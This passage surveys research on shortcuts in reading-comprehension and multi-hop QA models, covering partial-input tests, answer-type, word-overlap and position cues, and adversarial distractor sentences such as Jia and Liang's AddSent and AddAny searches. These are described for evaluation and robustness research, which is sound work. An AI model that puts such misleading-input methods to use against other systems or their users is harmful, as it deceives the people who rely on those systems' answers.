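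Adding paragraphs lowered the network's exact match score from 42.3% to 26.7%. Of the answers that changed from right to wrong, 96.3% included text from an added paragraph. The score fell less, from 43.1% to 34.0%, for a network also trained to mark the sentences supporting its answer. These results are good evidence that the systems were using the shortcut, though not on every question.

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how many questions a model can answer with part of the input missing. Suppose the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph gives the year, and another says when India became independent. The researchers run a model once without the first paragraph and once without the second, then keep the answer the model gives with higher confidence. If that answer is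 right, the model can answer the question correctly without connecting the two facts.

XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but all but 17.5 of those points could come from answering without connecting the supporting facts. The much simpler network from the original HotpotQA paper had about the same number of points left over. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement between the two models came from better use of shortcuts.

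That conclusion goes a little too far, because a model that connects the facts when it has both might still guess correctly when one is missing. The method would then count its answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their method also unfairly penalizes a model that has already learned the missing fact. The 17.5 points are the part of the score that this kind of shortcut cannot explain, and the model may have connected facts on other questions too.

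A model may behave oddly when part of its input is missing, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, suggest replacing that part with one from another item instead of removing it. For example, when a question from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, is paired with a passage about something else, an attentive model should switch to "no answer". Across ten datasets, most of them not reading tests, they found that how much models ignored part of the input depended mainly on the data.

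Researchers can test a large language model with and without the passage without retraining it. *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about epidemiology articles, tested four models this way. The models did worse with the wrong article than with no article, which suggests that they were using the text they were given. In one comparison, adding the right article raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking's exact-match score by about 20 points but barely raised GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini may have relied on prior knowledge or worked out the answers from the question and options, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

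### Making every step necessary

Adding better distractors to HotpotQA was difficult. When Min and colleagues chose as distractors the paragraphs that their single-paragraph system rated most likely to contain the answer, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1. After they retrained it with such distractors, it scored 60.1. The system still scored 53.1 when it had to find the answer among the two original paragraphs and 500 others.

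Other researchers wrote new questions. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) used templates and logical rules to build 2WikiMultiHopQA. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) objected that 2WikiMultiHopQA's small set of rules made the questions too easy for large models, and instead joined single-hop questions from existing datasets. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question about who that president was with one about who succeeded him.

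If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *k* steps with probability *p*ᵏ. If it can skip to the last step and still be right with probability *r*, adding steps does not prevent the shortcut. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, completing every step succeeds about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is the better strategy. A good dataset therefore needs *r* to be below *p*ᵏ.

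To lower *r*, MuSiQue removed the first answer from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and discarded the pair if a trained model could still find the answer in the passages. It also discarded questions that models could answer without the passage. The resulting dataset has about 25,000 questions, each requiring two to four steps. A single-hop model scored 30 F1 points lower on them than on earlier datasets, and the gap between humans and machines was three times as large.

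According to *GRASP* (2026), HotpotQA is now close to solved, and a Gemini model did surprisingly well on it without any passages. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) measured 81.5 F1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. The old shortcut still works with language models. Yun and colleagues gave one only a paragraph about the city of Greenfield and asked for the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace. It correctly answered "Hancock County", but when asked where Dismore was born, it labeled the question unanswerable.

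To block recall and shortcuts, Yun and colleagues rewrote MuSiQue passages around invented names and facts, then added paragraphs that lead step by step to wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0 F1 with only the original supporting passages, 62.0 with the rewritten ones and 57.3 after the misleading paragraphs were added. The invented facts lowered its score more than twice as much as the misleading paragraphs did, though some of that drop may come from mistakes by the language model that did the rewriting.

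## Which surface cues lead a system to the right words?

Partial-input tests miss shortcuts that use both the question and the passage, such as choosing a phrase of the right answer type that appears near words from the question. These shortcuts work well on SQuAD. A system can also favor the part of the passage where answers usually occur.

### Answer type and nearby words

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, designed a system around answer type and word overlap. One of their example questions is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" In the passage, one sentence describes building at many palaces and churches, and another lists two palaces and the church, each with its dates. Understanding the answer fully requires connecting the two sentences, but a system can simply pick the dates nearest to "St. Kazimierz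 Church", 1688–1692.

The simplest version of the system treats every run of up to ten words as a candidate answer and scores it by adding a type score and a context score. The type score compares the candidate and its neighboring words with the question word, or with the noun phrase after "what" or "which". The context score depends on how many of the question's words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the candidate. This version largely ignores word order, yet it reached 56.2 F1 on SQuAD's development set, five points more than the logistic regression of Rajpurkar and colleagues.

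A second version, FastQA, uses a recurrent network, which processes the words in order. The network scored 58.2 when it processed the passage without any information about the question. Marking each passage word with a 1 if it occurs in the question and a 0 otherwise raised the score to 71.8. With a softer measure of similarity and some smaller additions, FastQA reached 77.1 on the test set, against 77.3 for BiDAF and 77.9 for the best single system on the leaderboard at the end of 2016. FastQA lacks the elaborate word-by-word comparison of question and passage that BiDAF and its rivals used.

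Weissenborn and colleagues then inspected FastQA's answers by hand. Their rule (choose an answer of the right type that is close to the question's words) covered 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for 35 of 55 errors. In one error, the question asked which religion the Yuan discouraged in order to support Buddhism, and FastQA answered "Tibetan", which is right next to "Buddhism" in the passage, instead of "Taoism".

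"Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler" concludes that FastQA, and probably other systems, mostly learned to choose text that matches the expected answer type and appears near words from the question. FastQA's correct answers are weak evidence for this, because a careful reader's answers would usually fit the same rule. Its errors are better evidence, but its designers had built it around that rule. BiDAF's similar scores don't prove that it worked the same way.

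### One word of the question

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested BiDAF more directly in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* One SQuAD question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage, about the James Bond film *Spectre*, says that hackers targeted Sony in November 2014 and released details of executives' e-mails. BiDAF gave the right date even when the researchers cut the question down to "When", since the passage contains only one date.

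Sugawara and colleagues tested models on 12 datasets using only the first few words of each question, with BiDAF for the extractive and free-answer datasets and the Gated-Attention Reader for multiple choice. On SQuAD, BiDAF scored 14.9 F1 with one word, 25.0 with two and 44.6 with four, compared with 77.2 for the whole question. They counted a question as solved if the model scored at least 0.5 on it, and two words were enough to solve 22.4% of the questions. Similarly, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removed the least important words from an input one at a time. Models often kept their original prediction when only one or two words remained, while people's accuracy fell.

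Answer type cannot fully explain BiDAF's success when it is given only the first two words of a question. When Sugawara and colleagues examined 30 of the easier SQuAD questions by hand, only seven had a single plausible candidate in the passage. The opening words may also have helped BiDAF recognize familiar wording around an answer.

### The sentence most like the question

The researchers measured overlap by reducing words to their stems, dropping very common ones and finding the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On SQuAD, this sentence contained the answer 76.3% of the time, although the average passage has about five sentences. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on the questions where it did and 66.4 on the rest. Keeping only the most similar sentence raised the first score to 82.8, so the other sentences were mainly a source of wrong answers. Researchers had already exploited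 this weakness by adding misleading sentences that repeat the question's words.

Sugawara and colleagues then defined a hard subset of each dataset. A question is hard if the system scores zero when given only the question's first two words and the answer is outside the sentence most similar to the question. The scores below are F1 for the first five datasets, a word-overlap score called ROUGE-L for the next two, and accuracy for the last five.

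| Dataset | Whole question | First two words | Answer in most similar sentence (%) | Hard questions (%) | Score on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 25.0 | 76.3 | 15.7 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD with misleading sentences | 50.4 | 17.8 | 65.7 | 25.4 | 23.4 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 30.3 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 40.9 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 49.3 | 18.5 | 20.5 | 59.8 | 32.5 |
| WikiHop | 49.3 | 48.0 | 4.2 | 36.9 | 2.6 |
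| MS MARCO (search queries) | 36.4 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 15.4 |
| NarrativeQA (story summaries) | 43.7 | 13.0 | 52.6 | 28.2 | 39.6 |
| MCTest (stories) | 34.3 | 33.9 | 33.5 | 62.4 | 4.3 |
| RACE (English exams) | 42.7 | 37.7 | 23.2 | 58.8 | 23.5 |
| MCScript (short narratives) | 75.5 | 71.1 | 17.7 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| ARC Easy (science exams) | 43.9 | 37.0 | 48.7 | 53.9 | 20.6 |
| ARC Challenge (science exams) | 30.1 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 66.4 | 15.6 |

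On SQuAD, BiDAF fell from 77.2 F1 overall to 45.2 on the hard questions. This gap somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the hard questions were selected from those BiDAF had already failed once. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Questions with answers outside the most similar sentence make up 23.7% of the set and average 66.4. If the hard two-thirds of them averaged only 45.2, the rest would have to average above the maximum of 100, so the real drop may be a few points smaller.

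Selection matters much more in some of the other rows. On MCTest, the Gated-Attention Reader got 4.3% of the hard questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It did about as well with two words as with the whole question, so it probably gave many of the same answers both times. Removing the questions it got right with two words would then leave mostly questions it would get wrong with the whole question. The same probably happened on WikiHop, where a typical "question" is a database entry such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", and the first two words are often most of it.

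Given only one word of each question, the network scored 36.4% on the multiple-choice dataset RACE, where guessing gives 25%, and 70.9% on MCScript, where guessing gives 50%. Sugawara and colleagues suspected that in the questions it solved, the correct option shares more words with the passage than the wrong options do. On RACE, MCTest and MCScript, the network did no better when the answer was in the passage sentence most similar to the question. But the network was weak to begin with, and on MCTest it scored nine points below an earlier system, which had reached 43.2%.

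Hand-labeling gives some independent support for the split between easy and hard questions. Sugawara and colleagues labeled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset without knowing which were which. They set aside questions that were unsolvable or ambiguous, or that had only one candidate answer. On SQuAD, word matching was enough to answer 13 of the 22 remaining easy questions but only 5 of the 23 hard ones, and 11 of the hard ones required outside knowledge. The hard sample also had four ambiguous questions, compared with one in the easy sample, so poor reading is not the only reason for lost points. They advised against simply deleting the easy questions, since that could introduce new biases.

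### Where the answer usually is

Position is an even cruder cue, since it has nothing to do with what the words mean. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models only on the 28,263 SQuAD training questions with answers in the first sentence, about a third of the total. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of questions chosen at random. They tested both on the ordinary development set, where about two-thirds of the answers are in later sentences.

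| Training data | BiDAF (F1) | BERT (F1) | XLNet (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Only first-sentence answers | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Only first-sentence answers, with sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |
| Only first-sentence answers, with the best correction | 62.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

BERT scored 85.8 on development questions whose answers were in the passage's first sentence but only 12.1 on the others. It had learned to take answers from the first sentence almost regardless of the question.

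The correction in the last row gives the position cue to the model for free during training, so that the model has little reason to learn it. For each passage word *i*, BERT produces a probability *pᵢ* that the answer starts there. Ko and colleagues trained it on an adjusted probability instead:

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g·bᵢ)

Here *bᵢ* is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others, and *g* sets the strength of the bonus. The same adjustment applies to the end of the answer. At test time the model uses *pᵢ* alone.

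The bonus has to be large. It multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word, relative to any other word, by eᵍ. With *g* fixed at 1, that factor is only 2.7, so BERT itself still had to learn most of the preference for the first sentence, and it scored just 42.2 F1. When Ko and colleagues let the network set *g* for each question, *g* averaged 7.42, a factor of roughly 1,700. The bonus then accounted for nearly all of that preference, and BERT had to learn something else to choose the right words within the sentence.

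Shuffling the sentences worked slightly better for BERT and clearly better for XLNet. But Ko and colleagues rejected it as a general solution, because a model cannot learn to connect sentences from shuffled text and finer position cues could remain. Their own correction requires someone to know the cue in advance. It also worked less well on news articles. BERT scored 28.0 on NewsQA after training on first-sentence answers, and the correction raised that only to 44.5.

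The experiment shows how readily a model learns to use the first-sentence cue when the training data allows it, but it doesn't show that ordinary SQuAD models look mainly at the first sentence. After training on the full dataset, BERT scored 88.7 on questions with first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the rest.

### Why training favors such cues

Neural networks learn by changing their parameters to reduce errors on the training questions, and this procedure doesn't distinguish reading from a rule that happens to work. Lai and colleagues found that BERT learns shortcuts in fewer training steps and uses less of the network for them. They masked part of BERT's last layer and measured how many units it needed to reach 91 F1 on its training questions. It needed 96 units when the question word alone was enough to find the answer and 384 when the question required recognizing a paraphrase.

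One question asks where the president of Brazil lives. With 48 units, BERT could find "Palácio da Alvorada" when it was the only place name in the passage. When the passage also mentioned the Monumental Axis, a model trained on challenging questions gave that as its answer until it could use the entire layer.

Lai and colleagues also tracked BiDAF's scores as it trained on mixtures of the two versions. When 90% of the training questions had a shortcut, the score on shortcut questions rose quickly to about 85 F1, and the score on challenging questions then barely changed for 800 steps. When only 10% had a shortcut, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as BiDAF got better at paraphrases. Some of the remaining gap probably exists because a passage with fewer rival answers is easier for any reader, so the gap overstates reliance on the shortcut.

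To compare the cues, Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions where three shortcuts all led to the answer: it was in the first sentence, it was in the sentence that shared the longest run of words with the question, and it was the only name or date of the right type. They then tested the models on questions where only one shortcut worked. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, the models scored highest when that shortcut was position. They scored lower with only word overlap or only type, but still higher than when no shortcut worked, so they had learned a mixture of the three.

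Shinoda and colleagues measured how easy each cue is to learn by training models on growing portions of a dataset and testing how well each model predicted the answers in the next portion. The sum of −log₂ of the probability given to each correct answer is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers, and a more learnable cue needs fewer. For BERT on Natural Questions, the total was 6.3 kilobits when only position worked, 12.2 when only overlap worked and 11.8 when only type worked. On SQuAD, however, RoBERTa learned overlap more easily than position, with 3.7 kilobits against 4.2.

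In multiple-choice tests, Shinoda and colleagues compared word overlap with a statistical cue, a word in the answer options that tends to go with a right or wrong label. In RACE, the strongest such word is "and". The models learned overlap first, but the statistical cue became dominant after several hundred steps. They suggest that pretrained networks may already be able to detect repeated words but need many examples to learn a quirk of one dataset.

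Changing the mix of training questions evened out performance for some cues but not others. Trained on 5,000 SQuAD questions, BERT did equally well on first-sentence and later answers when about 70% of those questions had later answers. About 68% of the questions in the full SQuAD training set have later answers, which may be why Ko and colleagues found no position gap there. For overlap and answer type, almost no mixture closed the gap. Shinoda and colleagues concluded that balancing the data is not enough for these two cues, but questions that reword the passage or have several candidate answers may just be harder.

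*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik et al., 2023) checked this against human performance. It split SQuAD's validation questions in two by each of seven cues and compared scores on the two parts, for both models and human annotators. People's scores differed considerably for only one cue, answer length. General difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation for the gaps in overlap and type, although a network might still find paraphrases hard without relying on a shortcut. Larger models and those with more pretraining tended to depend less on the cues. Flan-T5, a language model trained on some 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, came close to the human level on average. T0, which had not been trained on SQuAD, was more sensitive to the cues than models fine-tuned on it, so SQuAD cannot be the only source of the problem.

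### What newer models do with the same cues

Encoder models with these habits are still widely used. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested five SQuAD-trained models with over 2.4 million combined monthly downloads, along with several they trained themselves. Most of the models were affected by five cues, including shared words, distance from the question's words and answer type, but not position.

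The position of the answer can affect large language models even though they don't have to output a position in the passage. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the document containing the answer to different places among 20 documents. In English, accuracy varied by up to 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2, and models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.

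Word overlap between question and text seems harder to do without, at least for small models. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes NoLiMa, a long-document test that avoids such overlap. For example, it asks which character has been to Dresden when the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B got 36.7% right on NoLiMa in texts of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Some of those errors may come from a lack of outside knowledge, such as where the opera house is, which the model needs when the words don't overlap.

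## What happens when a misleading sentence is added to the passage?

A system that picks a phrase of the right type near words from the question should be easy to mislead with a second such phrase. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this by adding one sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. In one passage, the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, an ensemble of BiDAF networks correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean". The added sentence is irrelevant to the question because it involves a different person, number and event.

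### Adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function A that takes a passage *p*, a question *q*, its recorded answer *a* and sometimes the model *f*, and returns an altered item. Let v be the F1 score of the model's answer to an item, and let D be the test set. The adversarial accuracy is the model's average score on the altered items:

Adv(*f*) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*), *f*)

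The sum runs over every item in D. If A changed nothing, this would be the ordinary test score.

The definition is useful only if A meets two conditions. First, the items it produces must be valid, meaning that a person would still judge the recorded answer correct. Otherwise A could delete the answer from the passage, and every reader would fail. Second, the altered item must be close to the original, a condition that Jia and Liang state only informally. Otherwise A could substitute an unrelated and much harder question.

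Researchers can easily change an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, so the correct label stays the same. Text has no equally safe change, because one different word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and in 2017 software could not paraphrase reliably. Jia and Liang therefore left the original passage *p* alone and added a sentence *s* to it, keeping the question *q* and recorded answer *a*, so (*p*, *q*, *a*) became (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*). The new item is valid as long as *s* does not contradict the recorded answer. They put *s* at the end because readers expect a passage to open with its topic, and a sentence in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

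### How AddSent builds a sentence

Their main program, AddSent, works in four steps. One of their examples is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. AddSent changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in a set of word vectors, where words that occur in similar contexts are close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, AddSent leaves the item as it was.
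2. It chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as people and abbreviations, and picked one fake answer for each. Here the real answer is a proper noun that the software did not recognize as a named entity, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. It combines the changed question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
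4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the statement. Three others then reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the recorded answer, which leaves at most five.

AddSent adds each approved version of the misleading sentence to the passage in turn, runs the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. If the crowdworkers approved none, the passage stays unchanged.

The finished sentence fits the rule that Weissenborn and colleagues had found explained most of FastQA's answers, because it contains a phrase of the right type and shares "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" with the question. A reader has to notice that NBC is not ABC or that foreign is not domestic to reject it.

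AddOneSent is a simpler version that adds one randomly chosen approved sentence. It never runs the model, so every model gets the same altered passages.

### Searching for gibberish

AddAny searches for any ten words, grammatical or not, that will mislead a particular model. It starts with ten words drawn at random from the thousand most common in a standard collection of English. Then it goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it runs the model with each of 20 other common words and each word of the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1, which is the average F1 of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

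The search needs these probabilities because changing one word rarely changes the model's top answer. Suppose a word lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.8, and all other answers have an F1 of zero. The top answer still has an F1 of 1, but the expected F1 has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8, so AddAny keeps the word. It stops when the top answer has an F1 of zero, or after six rounds. If it hasn't succeeded after three rounds, it adds four new random starting sequences.

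AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words, to test whether gibberish can mislead a model without lexical overlap. Both programs can require thousands of model runs per question, so Jia and Liang ran all their tests on 1,000 questions sampled from SQuAD's development set.

### How far the scores fell

They developed the programs on four systems, the single-network and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, two attention networks from 2016. The scores are F1.

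| Added text | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The average was 6.7 under AddAny. Even AddCommon lowered the average to 46.1, so ten common words could make a network miss an answer it had previously found, even though none were deliberately taken from the question.

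Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve more published systems that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With AddOneSent, the average was 46.6.

A higher score on the original questions gave little protection against AddSent. An ensemble called SEDT scored 80.1 F1 on the original questions and 35.0 under AddSent, while the Dynamic Chunk Reader scored 69.3 and 37.8. Combining several BiDAF networks added 4.5 points on the original passages and nothing under AddSent. The logistic regression from the original SQuAD paper fell from 50.4 to 23.2, so the problem was not limited to neural networks. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best under AddSent, scoring about 46, roughly six points above the next system. Jia and Liang suggest that a layer relating distant parts of the passage helped Mnemonic Reader collect evidence for the right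 answer, but they did not test this.

### Why AddOneSent is the fair comparison with people

Crowdworkers answered the same questions by copying text from the passage. Three people answered each version, and their majority answers scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

Much of the 13-point drop in human scores under AddSent comes from the scoring method. AddSent takes the worst answer across up to five versions of a passage, and a different group of people may slip on each version. If each group made careless mistakes on 5% of the questions, at least one of five groups would make one on about 23% of them, even if all five saw the same passage. A trained network does not have this problem because it normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same text.

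AddOneSent gives people one version per question, so careless mistakes do not accumulate. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen systems lost an average of 28.8. When people answered correctly on the original passage but incorrectly under AddSent, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four main systems.

### Which questions misled the systems

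Jia and Liang inspected 100 questions that the BiDAF ensemble had answered correctly until AddSent altered the passage. The added sentence had a different name in 75 of them, an antonym of a question word in 33 and a different number or date in 17, with some overlap. Even a sentence that offered no real answer could mislead BiDAF. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

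Because BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer separately, it sometimes placed only the end in the added sentence, which produced a very long answer. In 5.0% of the single network's failures, the answer was more than 29 words long, longer than any recorded answer in the development set.

AddSent was more likely to mislead the BiDAF ensemble on long questions than on short ones. Of the questions the ensemble still got right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it newly got wrong. AddSent has to change at least one word of the question before turning it into the added sentence. This may remove most of the overlap with a short question, but the added sentence still repeats nearly all of a long one.

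The systems also did better when the original passage repeated an exact phrase from the question. The question shared a run of four words with the passage in 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures. Some of the successes may therefore come from the same word matching as the failures, with the real answer sentence matching the question more closely than the added one.

### Do the sentences mislead other models?

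AddSent and AddAny choose text to defeat one model, so Jia and Liang also tested each of the four main systems on text chosen to defeat each of the other three.

| System tested (F1) | AddSent, aimed at it | AddSent, aimed at another | AddAny, aimed at it | AddAny, aimed at another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 27.3 | 31.6–32.7 | 7.6 | 44.9–58.4 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 29.4 | 33.4–34.8 | 11.7 | 51.1–60.5 |
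| BiDAF | 34.3 | 38.3–40.3 | 4.8 | 25.0–57.1 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 34.2 | 37.4–39.1 | 2.7 | 46.4–60.9 |

AddSent sentences that misled one system usually lowered the others' scores too. Every system scored lower on sentences chosen to mislead another system than on AddOneSent's randomly chosen sentences, which suggests that the systems shared a weakness. The effect of AddAny's gibberish was much more specific to the system it targeted. Its largest effect on another system came when text aimed at the BiDAF ensemble reduced the score of the closely related single BiDAF network to 25.0. AddAny's very low scores therefore show how badly an opponent with access to a model's probabilities could mislead that model, but they provide less evidence of a weakness common to all the systems.

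### Overstability and oversensitivity

Jia and Liang found that reading systems fail to react when a change in the text alters its meaning, a fault they named overstability. In another of their examples, the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the added sentence is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." The system answers "Chicago", as if the sentence were still about Tesla and 1880. An image classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise has the opposite fault, oversensitivity, since it reacts to a change that makes no difference.

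*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (Zhou, Huang and Zhu, 2019) illustrates overstability and oversensitivity with one passage. In the passage, New York has been the largest city in America since the 1790s, and Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. The question is which city in America was the largest in the 1790s. If "Canada" replaces "America", the passage no longer contains an answer, but an overstable system still answers "New York". If "the nineties of the 18th century" replaces "1790s", the answer should stay the same, but an oversensitive system may switch to "Philadelphia".

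They trace both faults partly to how networks represent words. "America" and "Canada" have similar vectors, while "1790s" and its longer paraphrase have quite different ones. This would help explain why AddSent works so well, since it chooses replacement names by how close their vectors are to those of the originals.

When Zhou, Huang and Zhu trained BERT on a sample of ordinary SQuAD questions, it scored 82.7 F1 on similar questions, 73.1 when software had substituted synonyms, and 48.8 on items with a change of meaning, including AddSent's. Overstability, the failure to notice a change of meaning, was the larger problem for BERT on these tests. Bad substitutions may explain some of the smaller drop, because the software used a simple procedure to choose synonyms.

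### Is this a fair test of reading?

One objection is that the added sentences are strange. No encyclopedia would mention the NBC division of Central Park, and one AddSent sentence says that the Alaskan Archipelago "are made up almost entirely of hamsters". A system trained on coherent Wikipedia paragraphs has not been trained to ignore sentences like these.

The test would be invalid if the added sentences confused people or changed the correct answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 sentences that had misled the BiDAF ensemble and found one that contradicted the recorded answer, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors that did not obscure the meaning. They also checked 100 AddAny failures and found no contradictions. They could not measure human accuracy on AddAny because they would have had to ask people thousands of questions per item,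 so the comparison with people covers only the grammatical sentences.

Without human checks, an added sentence can end up answering the question. In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new misleading sentences in the style of AddOneSent and checked them only automatically. Adding one such sentence lowered the F1 score of ELECTRA-Small, a small encoder model, from 83.9 to 29.3. But in 29 of 100 errors that Marcus reviewed, the added sentence had kept some of the question's nouns. For a question about how committees in the Scottish Parliament compare with those in other systems, the added sentence described the Scottish Parliament's committees as "like elephants in the African savannah". This is an absurd answer to the question, but Marcus acknowledges that rejecting it takes knowledge from outside the passage. The drop in F1 therefore probably exaggerates how badly ELECTRA-Small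 read.

The 36.4 F1 for the sixteen systems is a worst-case score. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, define ordinary risk as a model's average loss on naturally occurring data, and adversarial risk as its average loss after each example is given the most damaging change within some permitted distance. The altered examples need not resemble natural data, so the score does not estimate how well the systems would do on a fresh Wikipedia article.

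AddSent chooses from at most five candidate sentences, so its result is not a true worst case. A candidate chosen at random lowered the sixteen systems' average score by 28.8 points, and choosing the worst one lowered it by another 10.2, only about a quarter of the total drop. The more defensible conclusion is that these systems often failed to check whether the names, dates and other details in a sentence matched the question. Retraining BiDAF on misleading sentences mostly taught it to resist that particular form of attack.

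### How encoder models fared

The sixteen systems were all older than BERT. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) objects that researchers kept citing these systems' failures as if they applied to current models. One prominent 2020 paper used the result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should name the kind of model that failed, say whether much better models exist, and disclose whether someone designed the test to trick the model.

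In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran all four tests on the large versions of three encoder models trained only on ordinary SQuAD. These scores are exact match, so they are lower than F1 scores would be.

| Model | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny, aimed at others | AddCommon, aimed at others |
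|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 52.5 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 64.6 | 55.9 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 84.3 |

Under AddSent, the encoder models lost between 28% and 32% of their original scores, compared with 59% for Match-LSTM. The encoders' results on AddAny and AddCommon look even better, but Aspillaga and colleagues tested them with gibberish that earlier searches had found for other models. Gibberish found for one 2017 system had not worked well against the others either. The table therefore doesn't show how BERT would do against gibberish chosen to fool BERT.

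F1 scores for BERT on the same misleading sentences vary so much that the scoring method must be part of the reason. *QAInfomax* (2019) scored each question by the model's worst answer, as Jia and Liang had, and reported 51.0 on AddSent and 63.4 on AddOneSent for BERT-base. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) reported 63.7 and 72.3 for the same model, averaged over ten training runs, in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. The standard deviation between runs was about half a point, far too small for chance to explain the gap.

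The size of their test sets suggests an explanation. AddOneSent produces one version of each of 1,000 questions, but their set has 1,787 items, and their AddSent set has 3,560. Most likely, each set includes the 1,000 unaltered questions, and the score is an average over all items. If BERT-base scored its usual 87.2 on the unaltered questions, it must have averaged about 54 on the altered ones in both sets. The two papers' results would then roughly agree. This does not explain the even lower scores in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020), where a BERT model with 87.8 F1 on ordinary SQuAD scored 39.2 on AddSent and 52.6 on AddOneSent.

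The difference affects Bowman's estimate of progress. Bowman compared the score of the best system of 2017, an ensemble called ReasoNet, with the scores Zhou, Nie and colleagues gave for BERT and XLNet, and concluded that error rates had halved by 2019. But ReasoNet's 39.4 on AddSent is a worst-case score, while the later scores appear to be averages that include unaltered questions. Under the worst-case scoring in *QAInfomax*, BERT-base's error rate was only about a fifth lower than ReasoNet's.

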